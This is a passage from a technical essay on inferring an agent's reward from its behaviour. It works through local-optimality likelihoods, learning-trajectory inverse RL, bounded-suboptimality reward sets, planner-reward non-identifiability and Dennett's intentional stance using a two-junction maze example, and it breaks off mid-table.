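and taking logarithms gives

log P(u) ≈ ½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½log|−H| − (d/2)log 2π

Here H⁻¹ is the inverse of H, and |−H| is the determinant of −H. The gradient term is zero at a peak and negative elsewhere, so it counts against any reward that would put the demonstration on a slope. The determinant term favours steep peaks, where |−H| is large. The last term is the same for every candidate reward.

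Local optimality is enough because r(u) cancels, leaving a formula that doesn't depend on the height of the demonstrated peak or on rewards far from it. Suppose a path is a single number, and the demonstrator chose 0. Reward A is −2u², which peaks at 0, so g = 0, H = −4 and the log-likelihood is −0.23. Reward B is −2(u − 1)², which peaks at 1, so g = 4 and the log-likelihood is −2.23, making the demonstration about 7.4 times as probable under A as under B. Reward C matches A near 0 but has a second peak of the same shape at 20, ten units higher. The approximation gives C the same score as A, but with the exact formula the demonstration would be about 22,000 times less probable under C than under A.

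Levine and Koltun interpret the approximation as an assumption that the demonstrator improves actions locally and does not plan globally. Their example is a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a needlessly long route.

### How local demonstrations can reveal a wider reward

They tested the method on a simulated agent moving across a plane. The true reward had a peak in the centre, surrounded by four pits, with a penalty for large movements. They produced globally optimal demonstrations by dividing the plane into a grid and solving for the best paths, and locally optimal ones by starting from random actions and improving them. They found the best paths under each recovered reward from 32 new starting positions and measured how much true reward those paths lost.

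Both versions of Levine and Koltun's method converged on the correct policy from locally optimal demonstrations. The older method, which uses the exact formula, did not, and they report that adding more such demonstrations did not help. Some of the older method's error came from dividing the plane into a grid, so the assumption of global optimality was not the only cause.

Local demonstrations could reveal a reward for the whole plane partly because the simpler version of the method had only 26 numbers to find. It assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of 25 evenly spaced bumps and the movement penalty, so the slope of the reward beside one path helped determine weights that also shaped the reward elsewhere. The demonstrations also started from random positions. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that the method relies on features like these bumps to extend the reward to places the demonstrator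 never went.

They also recovered rewards from people driving a simulated car in three styles. Nobody knew the true reward, so they compared driving under the recovered reward with demonstrations they had held back. The average speeds for aggressive driving were almost identical, at 158.1 and 158.2 kilometres an hour. The speeds for tailgating matched less well, at 97.5 and 115.3.

The method needs a reward that changes smoothly and an agent whose actions have predictable effects. It treats every demonstration as only locally optimal, so it gains no extra information when the demonstrator has found the global optimum. Levine and Koltun point out that older methods can learn more from each example in that case.

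### What left-left reveals

In the two-junction maze, let a be the reward for right-right and b the reward for left-left. Mixed routes still earn nothing. If the learner turns right with probability p at each junction, its expected payoff and the slope of that payoff are

J(p) = ap² + b(1 − p)²
slope = 2ap − 2b(1 − p)

At left-left, p is 0 and the slope is −2b. Since p cannot fall any further, local optimality requires only that the slope is not positive, which means b ≥ 0. This condition does not involve the reward a, so as long as b is above zero, the learner would stay at left-left whether right-right earned 10, 1,000 or −1,000.

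Engineers handle limits such as p ≥ 0 with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that local optima of most smooth problems satisfy. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) describes how an observer can solve these conditions for the unknown weights in a demonstrator's costs. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) applies them to locally optimal demonstrations to infer constraints unknown to the observer. In the maze, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions again give b ≥ 0.

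The true rewards and the swapped ones both satisfy this condition. If Ada relied only on it, her odds would stay at 1:1, whether after one trip or five thousand. She would avoid the false conclusion but learn nothing about the reward at right-right.

The likelihood formula is less neutral than the condition because it favours steep peaks. When adapted to a peak at the edge of the possible range, the formula makes the probability of observing p = 0 proportional to the steepness there. The steepness is 8 under the true rewards and 20 under the swapped ones, so the formula favours the swapped rewards by 2.5 to 1. If Ada counted each of five trips as a separate demonstration of p, the odds would grow to about 98 to 1. She would be making the same error as before, though with odds far below the 3.3 million to 1 she reached then.

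### Watching the learner improve

A learner that ends at left-left has usually tried other policies on the way, and each change of policy is evidence about the reward it was learning to increase. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, pose the problem of recovering a reward from an agent that is still improving. They imagine a visitor who watches a friend learn a board game whose rules nobody can explain to him. He can learn from her mistakes and corrections what to avoid as well as what to do, and he may end up playing better than she does.

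Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that the learner follows the slope of its expected reward. If θₜ stands for the policy's parameters at step t and αₜ for the size of the step, then

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + αₜ × slope at θₜ

They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the kind of square the agent is on. The observer wants the weights, ω. The slope is then Ψₜω, where Ψₜ is a table of how a small change in each parameter would change the amount of each feature the agent meets. Writing Δₜ for the observed change θₜ₊₁ − θₜ, the observer chooses the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

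Σ ‖Δₜ − αₜΨₜω‖², summed over the observed steps

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution:

ω = (Σ αₜ²ΨₜᵀΨₜ)⁻¹ (Σ αₜΨₜᵀΔₜ)

The inverse exists only if the observed steps are varied enough to tell the features apart. The formula does not require the learner to end at the best policy.

Suppose Ben had watched the maze learner before it settled. It starts at p = 0.2, where its slope is −2.4, and on the way down it passes p = 0.1, where its slope is −5.2. Putting these values into the slope formula gives two equations:

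0.4a − 1.6b = −2.4
0.2a − 1.8b = −5.2

The only solution is a = 10 and b = 4, so a/b is 2.5. Ben would recover the true rewards even though the learner was heading for the worse route. When he saw the learner only after it had settled, he gave the true rewards a probability of 29 per cent.

The calculation works because the learner still occasionally makes two right turns. The reward for right-right slows the fall in p less at p = 0.1 than at p = 0.2, so the slope is 2.2 times as steep at p = 0.1. Under the swapped rewards, the slopes would be −14.4 at p = 0.2 and −17.2 at p = 0.1, which is only 1.2 times as steep. This evidence is gone once p reaches 0, because the learner no longer turns right.

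### Inverting a different kind of update

Jacq and colleagues assume that the learner makes larger and more deliberate changes, called soft policy improvements. It works out the value of each action under its current policy, including a bonus for keeping its choices varied. It then adopts a new policy that picks actions with probability proportional to exp(value/c), where c sets the size of the bonus. If π₁ is the policy before the change and π₂ the policy after it, the observer can compute a reward

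r̄(s, a) = c × ln π₂(a | s) + cγ × (expected difference between π₁ and π₂ in the next situation)

The factor γ sets how much the next step's reward counts relative to the current one's. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Jacq and colleagues prove that r̄ differs from the true reward only by a potential-based shaping reward, the kind that would have made circling worthless in the boat race. The same policy is therefore best under both rewards.

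In a small grid world, the learner's first policy was random and scored −19.7. One soft improvement raised the score to 0.72. The observer used only these two policies to recover a reward whose best policy scored 5.68, the highest possible. The observer knew both policies exactly, and the learner followed the rule the observer assumed.

Jacq and colleagues then gave the observer only 1,000 recorded actions for each update and varied how the learner learned. The average scores were as follows.

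| Learner's method | Updates observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps between a random policy and the best one | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

On three of four simulated robots, including HalfCheetah, the observer also ended with a higher score than the learner reached while being observed. On the fourth, a one-legged robot called Hopper, the observer ended up worse than the learner's first recorded policy. Jacq and colleagues suggest that the robot fell over so often early in training that the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding. If they are right, the observer made much the same mistake as Ada.

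These results are weaker evidence about stuck learners than they seem, because Jacq and colleagues stopped the learning while there was still room to improve, rather than letting the learners get stuck. Under exact soft improvement, a policy stops changing only when it is optimal, so an observer who uses this model will take an unchanging policy as proof that the agent has succeeded. If π₁ and π₂ are identical, the difference term is zero and the formula gives the highest reward to whatever the agent does most.

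The formula would also give the wrong result for the maze learner while it was still learning. After its first adjustment, the learner goes left-left on 68 per cent of trips and right-right on 3 per cent. An observer who treated each complete route as one choice, and assumed a soft improvement, would wrongly conclude that left-left had the higher reward. The learner had only slightly adjusted a probability that started on the wrong side of 2/7.

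The observer's calculation can also get stuck in a local optimum. In the larger environments, Jacq and colleagues found that fitting the reward directly had this problem and gave poor rewards for unfamiliar situations. They avoided it by starting the fit from the reward that would explain the learner's last policy if that policy were optimal. For a learner stuck at left-left, that starting reward would be wrong, and the fit would need to move away from it.

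### Unknown steps and noisy records

The least-squares calculation for the maze requires the size of each step. If Ben knew only that the step size was constant, he could still recover the ratio of 2.5, though not the rewards themselves. If every step could have a different, unknown size, he would know only that p was falling. At p = 0.2 that implies a < 4b, which both the true and the swapped rewards satisfy.

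The reward is easier to recover when the policy has several parameters, because the direction of a step carries information even when its length does not. Suppose the learner has a separate probability for each junction, 0.1 at the first and 0.2 at the second. The slopes are 0.2a − 0.8b and 0.1a − 0.9b, or −1.2 and −2.6. The second probability therefore falls 2.17 times as fast as the first, whatever the step size, and this happens only if a/b = 2.5. When the step sizes are unknown, Ramponi and colleagues use this kind of information to estimate the reward weights with the step sizes held fixed, then the step sizes with the weights held fixed, and repeat until neither changes.

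An observer usually sees actions and has to estimate the policy from them. In the maze, the learner's first adjustment lowers p by only 0.024. To measure that change to within about 10 per cent, Ben would need to watch roughly 26,000 trips before the adjustment and the same number after it. Ramponi and colleagues prove that watching more learning steps removes only part of the error caused by noisy slopes. The rest shrinks only as the observer sees more behaviour from each policy. In their grid experiments, however, this remaining error had little effect.

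In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) pool the records of consecutive attempts and treat them as coming from one policy. Larger pools contain more data but mix policies that differ more. The method therefore requires the learner to change slowly, and assumes the observer knows the step size. But the reward can be any function a neural network can represent, not just a weighted sum of chosen features.

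They tested it on a seven-by-seven grid, pooling 15 attempts at a time from a total of 5,000. A policy trained on the recovered reward earned as much as one trained on the true reward. The first 750 attempts were enough to show the rough shape of the reward. When the observer's model of the policy had twice as many hidden units as the learner's own network, performance dropped by about a fifth.

### Learners that follow another rule

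Ramponi and colleagues tested their method on four kinds of learner in a grid world, only one of which used a plain policy gradient. It recovered the reward weights in every case, so it can work even when the learner does not follow the gradient exactly. Jacq and colleagues' method failed to recover the weights of the policy-gradient learner. Ramponi and colleagues' method also found a good reward for Hopper, but they had specified that the reward depended on two features, the distance moved and the force used. Jacq and colleagues had used a neural network without specifying these features, so the extra information may partly explain the better result.

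A learner that follows a different rule is more of a problem. A meliorating pigeon, for example, can shift its time in a way that lowers its total food. Watching the bird learn would not correct an observer who assumed it was following the gradient of its total reward, because she would be wrong about its learning rule.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that what an observer can infer about a learner's rewards depends heavily on the rule she assumes the learner follows. If she knows only that the learner's average shortfall shrinks towards zero, she can identify its preferred action but not, in general, how much it values the others. For example, if an agent always takes the same action, a reward for that action alone explains its behaviour no better than equal rewards for every action. If the learner is noisily optimal and its value estimates converge on the true values, the observer can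 also recover the relative sizes of the rewards from how often it takes each action.

They also prove that an observer who always assumes the learner's last action was the best will lose hardly more than the learner. This guarantee is worthless for the learner at left-left, because an observer who copied that learner would lose just as much.

*DIML* (2026) extends the approach to several agents learning at once. It reconstructs the rules that reward them by calculating what each agent would have received for acting differently, then finding the rules that explain how the agents adapted. Most of the evidence comes from the period before their behaviour settles, which equilibrium-based methods discard. The observer still has to supply a model of how the agents learn.

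### Places the learner never went

An observer cannot recover a reward from a record of learning if the reward had no effect on that learning. If the maze learner had started at p = 0.01, it would have made two right turns only once in 10,000 trips. Even if Ben already knew b, a 1 per cent error in the slope at that point would shift his estimate of a by nearly 4. In Sivakumar and colleagues' grid, the estimates varied most for the squares the learner seldom visited.

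Extensive coverage does not help distinguish two possible rewards that always coincide, as the rewards for getting the coin and for reaching the end of the level did in the CoinRun agent's training. A record of learning also provides evidence only about the training reward, which may differ from the agent's own goal.

Watching many learners with varied starting points can reveal more of the reward than watching one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes an observer who watches a succession of agents, each following noisy slopes of the same reward, which may have several peaks. She estimates the reward from their movements. She cannot choose where the agents go, but she knows how their starting points are distributed, which Ben had to guess.

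The observer also has to notice when the learner reaches a limit. At p = 0 the slope is still −8, but p can't go any lower. If Ben kept adding steps where p stays at 0 to his least-squares calculation, each would count as evidence that the slope was zero, and his estimate of b would move towards zero. The slope is zero at a smooth local optimum and nearly zero on a flat region, although Ramponi and colleagues state that it is zero only if the learner is optimal.

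### Bounds in place of optimality

When nobody recorded the learning, an observer may still know roughly how far each agent falls short. Kim and colleagues replace the assumption of optimality with a declared bound. For each demonstrator, someone states a number ε, and the observer keeps every reward r for which

(most that any policy could earn under r) − (what the demonstrator earns under r) ≤ ε

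She does this for all the demonstrators and keeps only the rewards that pass every test. Kim and colleagues call these the feasible reward set. They scale the rewards to add up to 1 so that ε has a fixed meaning. They do not need a model of how the demonstrators make mistakes, but the declared bounds must be true.

If the bounds on how suboptimal each demonstrator is are correct, adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of candidate rewards but never removes the true reward. Kim and colleagues prove that the set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator spends enough time, relative to its bound, on actions that no earlier demonstrator took. They also prove that the remaining error is small when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves nearly optimally and their bounds are small.

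Their more surprising result holds even when no demonstrator is close to the optimum, provided that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator would fall further short under that reward than its bound allows. In the maze, for example, suppose the observer knows that mixed routes earn nothing and that a and b add up to 14. The left-left learner falls short by 6, and that bound allows any a from 0 to 10. A second agent goes right-right on half its trips and takes a mixed route on the rest. It earns 5 on average, half of what it could, so its true bound is 5. Under the swapped rewards it would earn 2 and fall short by 8, so the observer can reject them. The remaining rewards have a between 6 and 10, and under any of them right-right is either the best route or within 2 of it.

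A hundred more learners stuck at left-left would add nothing to this, because each would repeat the same constraint.

Kim and colleagues tested the idea on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the recovered reward, and the average shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all 20. A version of the noisily optimal model hardly improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. They also trained a small language model to judge answers to arithmetic problems, using five simulated demonstrators that each handled only one of five tools correctly. With all five demonstrators, the trained judge ranked the best answer above a slightly worse one 75 per cent of the time, while the noisily optimal version averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

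The weak point is the bound, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may be unavailable in practice. They suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking how well the recovered reward performs. For a stuck agent, a bound that is too tight can exclude the true rewards. The left-left learner falls short by 6 under its true rewards, so an observer who assumed it fell short by at most 5 would have to reject them. A bound of zero amounts to assuming optimality, which leads to Ada's conclusion that left-left earns at least as much as right-right.

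## Inferring the goal together with the agent's way of planning

An observer may have no record of an agent's learning and no bound on how far it falls short. She can still try to describe how it plans, treating the planner as a second unknown alongside the reward. If R is a candidate reward and p a candidate planner, she computes

P(R, p | record) ∝ P(R) × P(p) × P(record | R, p)

and adds up the results over all planners to see how probable each reward is.

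Suppose Ada considers two planners in the two-junction maze. One always finds the best route. The other is the limited planner described earlier, which starts from left-left and changes one turn at a time. She gives the limited planner a probability of 10 per cent. Only the limited planner goes left-left under the true rewards, but both planners do under the swapped rewards. Her odds are therefore 10 to 1 for the swapped rewards, and watching more trips doesn't change them, because each planner takes the same route every time.

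Ada still favours the wrong goal, but further trips no longer make her more confident. If she had thought the two planners equally likely, her odds would have been only 2 to 1. Her conclusion therefore depends heavily on what she believed about planners beforehand.

### Agents that stop planning early

In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Tan, Mann and colleagues model an agent that plans a limited distance ahead, acts, and then plans again. They note that 18-month-old infants offer help to adults whose plans they have seen fail, so people can apparently recognise a goal even when it isn't reached.

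The modelled agent repeats four steps:

1. It draws a random search budget, which is the number of situations it will examine.
2. It searches ahead from where it is, favouring situations that seem to lie on a short route to the goal.
3. When the budget runs out, it adopts the plan that leads to the last situation it picked.
4. It follows this plan until the plan ends or something unexpected happens, and then plans again.

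During the search, the agent picks situation s with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ), where f(s) is the cost of getting to s plus a rough estimate of the distance left to the goal, and γ sets how random the search is. With Tan and colleagues' main settings, the budget averages 38 situations, and about one search in eight stops after ten or fewer.

This model puts the randomness in the planning, whereas the noisily optimal model puts it in each action. In an invented example, a noisily optimal agent steps away from its goal one time in ten, so six such steps in a row have a probability of one in a million. An agent that stops planning too soon three times in ten, and then follows a bad plan made up of those six steps, takes them with a probability of 30 per cent.

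An observer cannot consider every plan the agent might have made. Sequential Inverse Plan Search, the algorithm Tan and colleagues propose, keeps a limited set of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. After each move, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move. It extends a guessed plan only when the agent reaches its end or departs from it, so it doesn't have to work out a complete policy for every goal. It also replaces unlikely guesses with copies of likely ones, and sometimes brings back a discarded goal or revises a plan from about the point where it went wrong.

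### Keys, gems and a wrong turning

The algorithm was tested in a maze with locked doors and three coloured gems, where each key opens one door and is then used up. In one example, the agent wants the blue gem but sets off without a key it needs for the second door, and has to go back for it. When the agent picks up its first key, the algorithm judges the yellow gem to be the most likely goal. It switches to the blue gem once the agent turns back for the other key.

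In a second example, the agent uses its first key on a door that brings it nearer the blue gem, without realising that it needed to collect two more keys first. It can now never reach the gem. The algorithm rules out the red gem when the agent walks past the door to it, then infers that the goal is the blue gem when the agent opens the wrong door. Tan and colleagues point out that some earlier methods assume an agent's goal is always achievable, so they cannot identify the goal after an irreversible mistake.

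Eight people also judged the agent's goal at every sixth step of ten paths, six of which were suboptimal or failed. The algorithm's estimates correlated with their average judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a method based on the noisily optimal model. On the path where the agent turned back, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80. The noisily optimal method kept giving the yellow gem a high probability after the agent turned back, because it treated undoing earlier steps as fairly likely noise.

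This was a small pilot study, and agreement with people is not the same as accuracy. On a larger set of paths in the gem maze, the algorithm ranked the true goal first 74 per cent of the time after a quarter of the path, compared with 44 per cent for the noisily optimal method. After three quarters of the path, the noisily optimal method was slightly ahead, at 80 per cent to 74. The researchers gave this method an unrealistic advantage by specifying beforehand which situations the paths would visit. The new algorithm also had an advantage, because the suboptimal paths came from the planning model it assumed. On paths produced by five people, it ranked the true goal first 79 per cent of the time after three quarters of the path. In another task, building words from blocks, its accuracy fell from 87 to 43 per cent when the agents estimated distance more crudely than it assumed.

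The model also handles stuck agents poorly, because it draws a new budget each time the agent plans. Suppose Ada believes that, under the true rewards, the agent's search misses right-right on three trips in ten and the agent goes left-left instead. Five left-left trips then have a probability of 0.3⁵, or about one in 400, so she again becomes confident that the rewards are swapped. To avoid this, she has to allow for the possibility that the agent has a limitation that lasts from trip to trip, as the one-turn-at-a-time planner does.

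### False beliefs about how the world works

An agent can plan well and still fail because it is wrong about what its actions do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use this idea to explain people's mistakes. They define the value of taking action a in situation s as

Q(s, a) = the average of [reward + γ × value of the next situation]

where γ discounts later rewards. The average runs over the outcomes the person expects, which may differ from the real ones. The researchers then look for the expectations that make the recorded actions most probable, assuming that the person is noisily optimal given those expectations.

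To do this, they need tasks with known rewards, preferably several. With only one task, an observer could explain any action by supposing the person expected it to lead straight to the target. With several targets, the same expectations have to explain the person's actions towards all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried considering only outcomes that some available action could actually produce.

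They tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, placed at any of nine sites. Players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity, and their actions best fitted a slower version of the game. The researchers then had a program replace each of the player's actions with one that would move the craft as the player seemed to expect. With this help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

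Nobody could observe the players' beliefs, so this improvement is only indirect evidence that the method had identified them correctly. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which may have made landing easier whatever the players believed. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that people might know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too demanding.

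In a simulated grid world, they recovered accurate rewards by first learning the agent's beliefs from tasks with known rewards. Estimating rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than their method. In the maze, an agent that wrongly believed the second right turn was blocked would also go left-left, so we cannot tell from the trips alone whether the cause is this belief, limited planning or a different reward.

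### When the model of the planner is wrong

*Human irrationality*, which includes the short-sighted agent from the first section, measures how much harm a wrong model of the planner can do. The grid has five squares on each side, with holes that cost 10 and two rewards worth between 0 and 4. The agent moves in its chosen direction 80 per cent of the time and slips sideways otherwise. There are 25 possible pairs of rewards, and the observer's score is

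log loss = −ln(probability given to the true pair)

where lower is better. An observer who ignores the behaviour and treats all 25 pairs as equally likely scores 3.2. One who becomes so sure of a wrong pair that she gives the true one a probability of 0.1 per cent scores 6.9. The researchers found that using the noisily optimal model for agents with other biases could be worse than making no inference at all.

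An imperfect model of the agent's planning can still help the observer, however. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength made much better inferences than one who assumed the agent was noisily optimal. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed planning distance and a steep discount on later rewards, also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness.

An observer with the right model can learn more from a limited agent than from a perfect one. Suppose the distant reward is worth 4 and the near one is worth either 1 or nothing. A far-sighted agent heads for the distant reward in both cases, which reveals nothing about the near one. An agent that plans only five steps ahead goes to the near reward only when it is worth 1. All these agents were simulated, and the researchers note that learning this much from real people would require precise models of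 their irrationality.

Steinhardt and Evans describe other mistakes that come from misjudging what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew the opening hours may infer that she wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work might believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation suggests different preferences.

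Steinhardt and Evans argue against assuming that the true explanation will eventually be favoured because it predicts the details of behaviour better. They point to models of language, where simpler models that mostly ignored grammatical structure predicted text better than models built on it, contrary to what linguists expected. They suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as whether the woman at the café looks for another café or simply walks home.

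### Every reward fits every policy

A more basic difficulty remains even if the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that for every policy π and every reward R there is a planner p for which

p(R) = π

The one-line proof is to let p be the planner that produces the agent's policy π whatever reward it receives, so π is consistent with every reward. Watching the agent for longer cannot help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows everything the agent would do. Rajcic and Søgaard give an everyday example, in which a mouse sees a rival moving away from some cheese. The rival may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell.

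This is a serious problem for anyone trying to help the agent get what it values. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward under which the result falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall. The agent's behaviour cannot rule out that reward without assumptions about how the agent plans.

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate pairs of planner and reward that reproduce any policy without giving a sensible account of it. For an agent that turns left at both junctions of the maze, they are:

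| Pair | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for each left turn, 0 for each right turn | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 for each left turn, 0 for each right turn | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Turns left whatever the reward |

In the fully rational pair, whatever the agent does is exactly what it wants, much as a bottle cap could be said to have the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. In the anti-rational pair, the agent hates turning left and always picks what it hates most. In the indifferent pair, the agent wants nothing. All three predict the same trips as the true account, in which the learner got stuck.

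### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. Writing K for this length, their argument has two steps:

K(policy) ≤ K(any pair that fits it) + a little
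K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(policy) + a little

A program can get the policy from any fitting pair by running the planner on the reward, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. A program can also build each degenerate pair from the policy with a few more instructions, so the degenerate pairs are at most slightly more complex than the policy. Therefore, no fitting pair can be much simpler than the degenerate ones.

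The result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which a single symbol stands for the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict it to languages that can express the steps of the construction briefly. They also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem. Requiring only the planner or only the reward to be simple does not solve it either, because in each degenerate pair one of the two is trivial.

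Preferring simpler explanations also fails to distinguish a sensible reward from its exact opposite. If a planner and a reward fit the policy, one can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs back before using them. The new pair produces the same behaviour and is hardly any more complex.

They go further and conjecture that a sensible account of a person is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify the exact size of each bias, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate or for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds, so a sensible account needs information that the policy does not contain. They argue for this conjecture but do not prove it. If it is wrong, the sensible account may be about as simple as the degenerate ones, but simplicity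 still gives no reason to choose it.

### Adding assumptions about the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires assumptions that behaviour alone cannot supply, not that it is hopeless. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions.

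Every successful method in this section depends on such assumptions. Tan and colleagues assume a limited search budget, and Reddy and colleagues supply known rewards. Ben could recover the maze rewards from the course of learning only because he knew the learning rule.

How much this matters depends on the agent. An engineer who wrote a training algorithm knows how it turns reward into changes of policy, so the theorem is no great obstacle to answering questions about the training reward. It is a bigger obstacle to inferring the trained agent's own goal, because nobody wrote that agent's planner. A pigeon's planner is a hypothesis that other experiments can make more or less plausible. Vaughan's experiment, for example, counts against a planner that only takes steps that raise total food. But if the reward's sign were reversed, a planner that reversed it back would pass every such test. Biologists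 reject such a planner because they have no reason to think that evolution would produce one, a judgement that draws on knowledge from outside the experiment.

### Looking inside the agent

A second reply is to use evidence other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player with a very strong hand, who might want to win money or might want to flatter her opponent by letting him win. The two rewards are exact opposites here. She calls his bet instead of folding. If she wants money, she must think she will probably win, and if she wants to flatter him, she must think she will probably lose.

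Suppose we could read the procedure a poker player follows when deciding whether to call. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from her opponent's confident manner and calls if it is below one half. The two procedures produce the same action in this hand but serve different goals. However, it is hard to know what the parts of a procedure mean. A programmer can label a variable "chance of winning", but brains and trained networks have no such labels.

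Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals have a recognisable form inside a system, because very different internal arrangements can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against looking inside agents in general, because the classifier had to compare the raw weights of separately trained networks, whereas a researcher studying one network can also watch its internal activity and change parts of it to see what happens. Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse that searches for something yellow might reliably find cheese without representing cheese internally.

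Evidence from inside a stuck agent could show whether its goal or its planning explains its behaviour, if that evidence revealed which plans it considered and how it valued them. A planner that considers right-left, rejects it, and never considers right-right has a different problem from one that considers right-right and gives it a low value.

### Dennett's reply

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to reject the problem. Taking the intentional stance towards a system means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals and predicting its behaviour accordingly. If the predictions are good, then on this view the system has those goals in the only sense that matters, and an observer who has found the most predictive description has missed nothing about what the agent wants. What Hubinger and colleagues call the behavioural objective would then be the only objective.

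McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) develop a mathematical version of the idea in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They describe a system by how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. An interpretation of the system consists of an imagined environment, which need not resemble the real one, and an event that counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the chance that success happens at least once in that environment.

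McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. They also prove that a system is the uniquely best one for some interpretation exactly when its behaviour involves no chance. One can always suppose that such a system believes any departure from what it does would make success impossible. They doubt that this would often be a useful way to explain a real agent. But they acknowledge that they cannot yet use their framework to determine which permissible interpretations are better, and that it leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is more productive for some systems than for others.

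They suspect that the answer lies in the agent's limits, and begin to model these by asking whether a system is the best among those with, for example, the same memory. This does not yet cover a learner stuck at left-left, because it could follow right-right without a better memory. Left-left would be the best available policy only if we excluded every policy the learner could not reach by small improvements from its starting point, and to do that we would have to describe how it learned.

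### A better option comes within reach

The maze provides a test of Dennett's view. As long as nothing changes, "it wants to go left-left" predicts every trip correctly. Now suppose that someone starts paying 6 for each mixed route and leaves the other rewards at 10 and 4. The learner's expected payoff becomes

J(p) = 10p² + 12p(1 − p) + 4(1 − p)²

with slope 4 + 4p, which is positive for every p. The learner leaves left-left and climbs all the way to right-right. If left-left had earned 10 and right-right 4, with mixed routes again paying 6, the slope would have been 4p − 8, which is always negative, and the learner would have stayed where it was.

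The description that predicted every earlier trip therefore fails as soon as a better option comes within reach. This does not refute Dennett, who can say that the better description was always the one that would also predict behaviour in the altered maze. But that answer gives up the convenient part of his view, that the goal is whatever best predicts the behaviour an observer has seen. The goal now depends on what the agent would do in situations she has not seen, and she can be wrong about those.

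Rajcic and Søgaard take Dennett's view to mean that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. Someone who only needs to predict trips through the unchanged maze can harmlessly say that the learner wants to go left-left, but it is a mistake to rely on that description to predict what will happen after a change. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that goal-directed behaviour that comes from local, step-by-step improvement is not guaranteed to be optimal over the whole course, as the learner at left-left illustrates.

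When they deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively, they mean that any measure describes only the fit between a system and the observer's model. That fit can still be informative. Two observers with different models made different forecasts for the altered maze, and the learner's behaviour matched only one forecast.

Dennett's view has more trouble with Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair. Suppose the learner's rewards were −10 for right-right, −4 for left-left and −6 for mixed routes, and it always adjusted p to lower its expected reward. It would behave exactly like the real learner in both versions of the maze, so forecasting its behaviour could not show which description is right. A supporter of Dennett can reject the reversed pair because the intentional stance treats agents as roughly rational, but that is an assumption about the planner. The choice of description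 also matters to anyone who wants to help the learner. Paying for mixed routes raises its reward per trip from 4 to 10 on one description and lowers it from −4 to −10 on the other.

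## Experiments that tell a stuck agent from one with another goal

Rewarding mixed routes made the maze learner abandon left-left under one set of rewards but not the other. An observer who can change an agent's circumstances can use other tests to tell the two explanations apart, though some tests that look decisive are not. The table applies seven tests to the two-junction maze. The stuck learner has the true rewards, 10 for right-right and 4 for left-left, while the learner with another goal has the swapped rewards, which make left-left the best route.

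| Test | If the learner is stuck | If it has another goal |
|---|---|---|
| Start it midway, at p = 0.5 | Moves to right-right | Moves to left-left |
| Restart it ten times from random points | About seven end at right-right | About three end at right-right |
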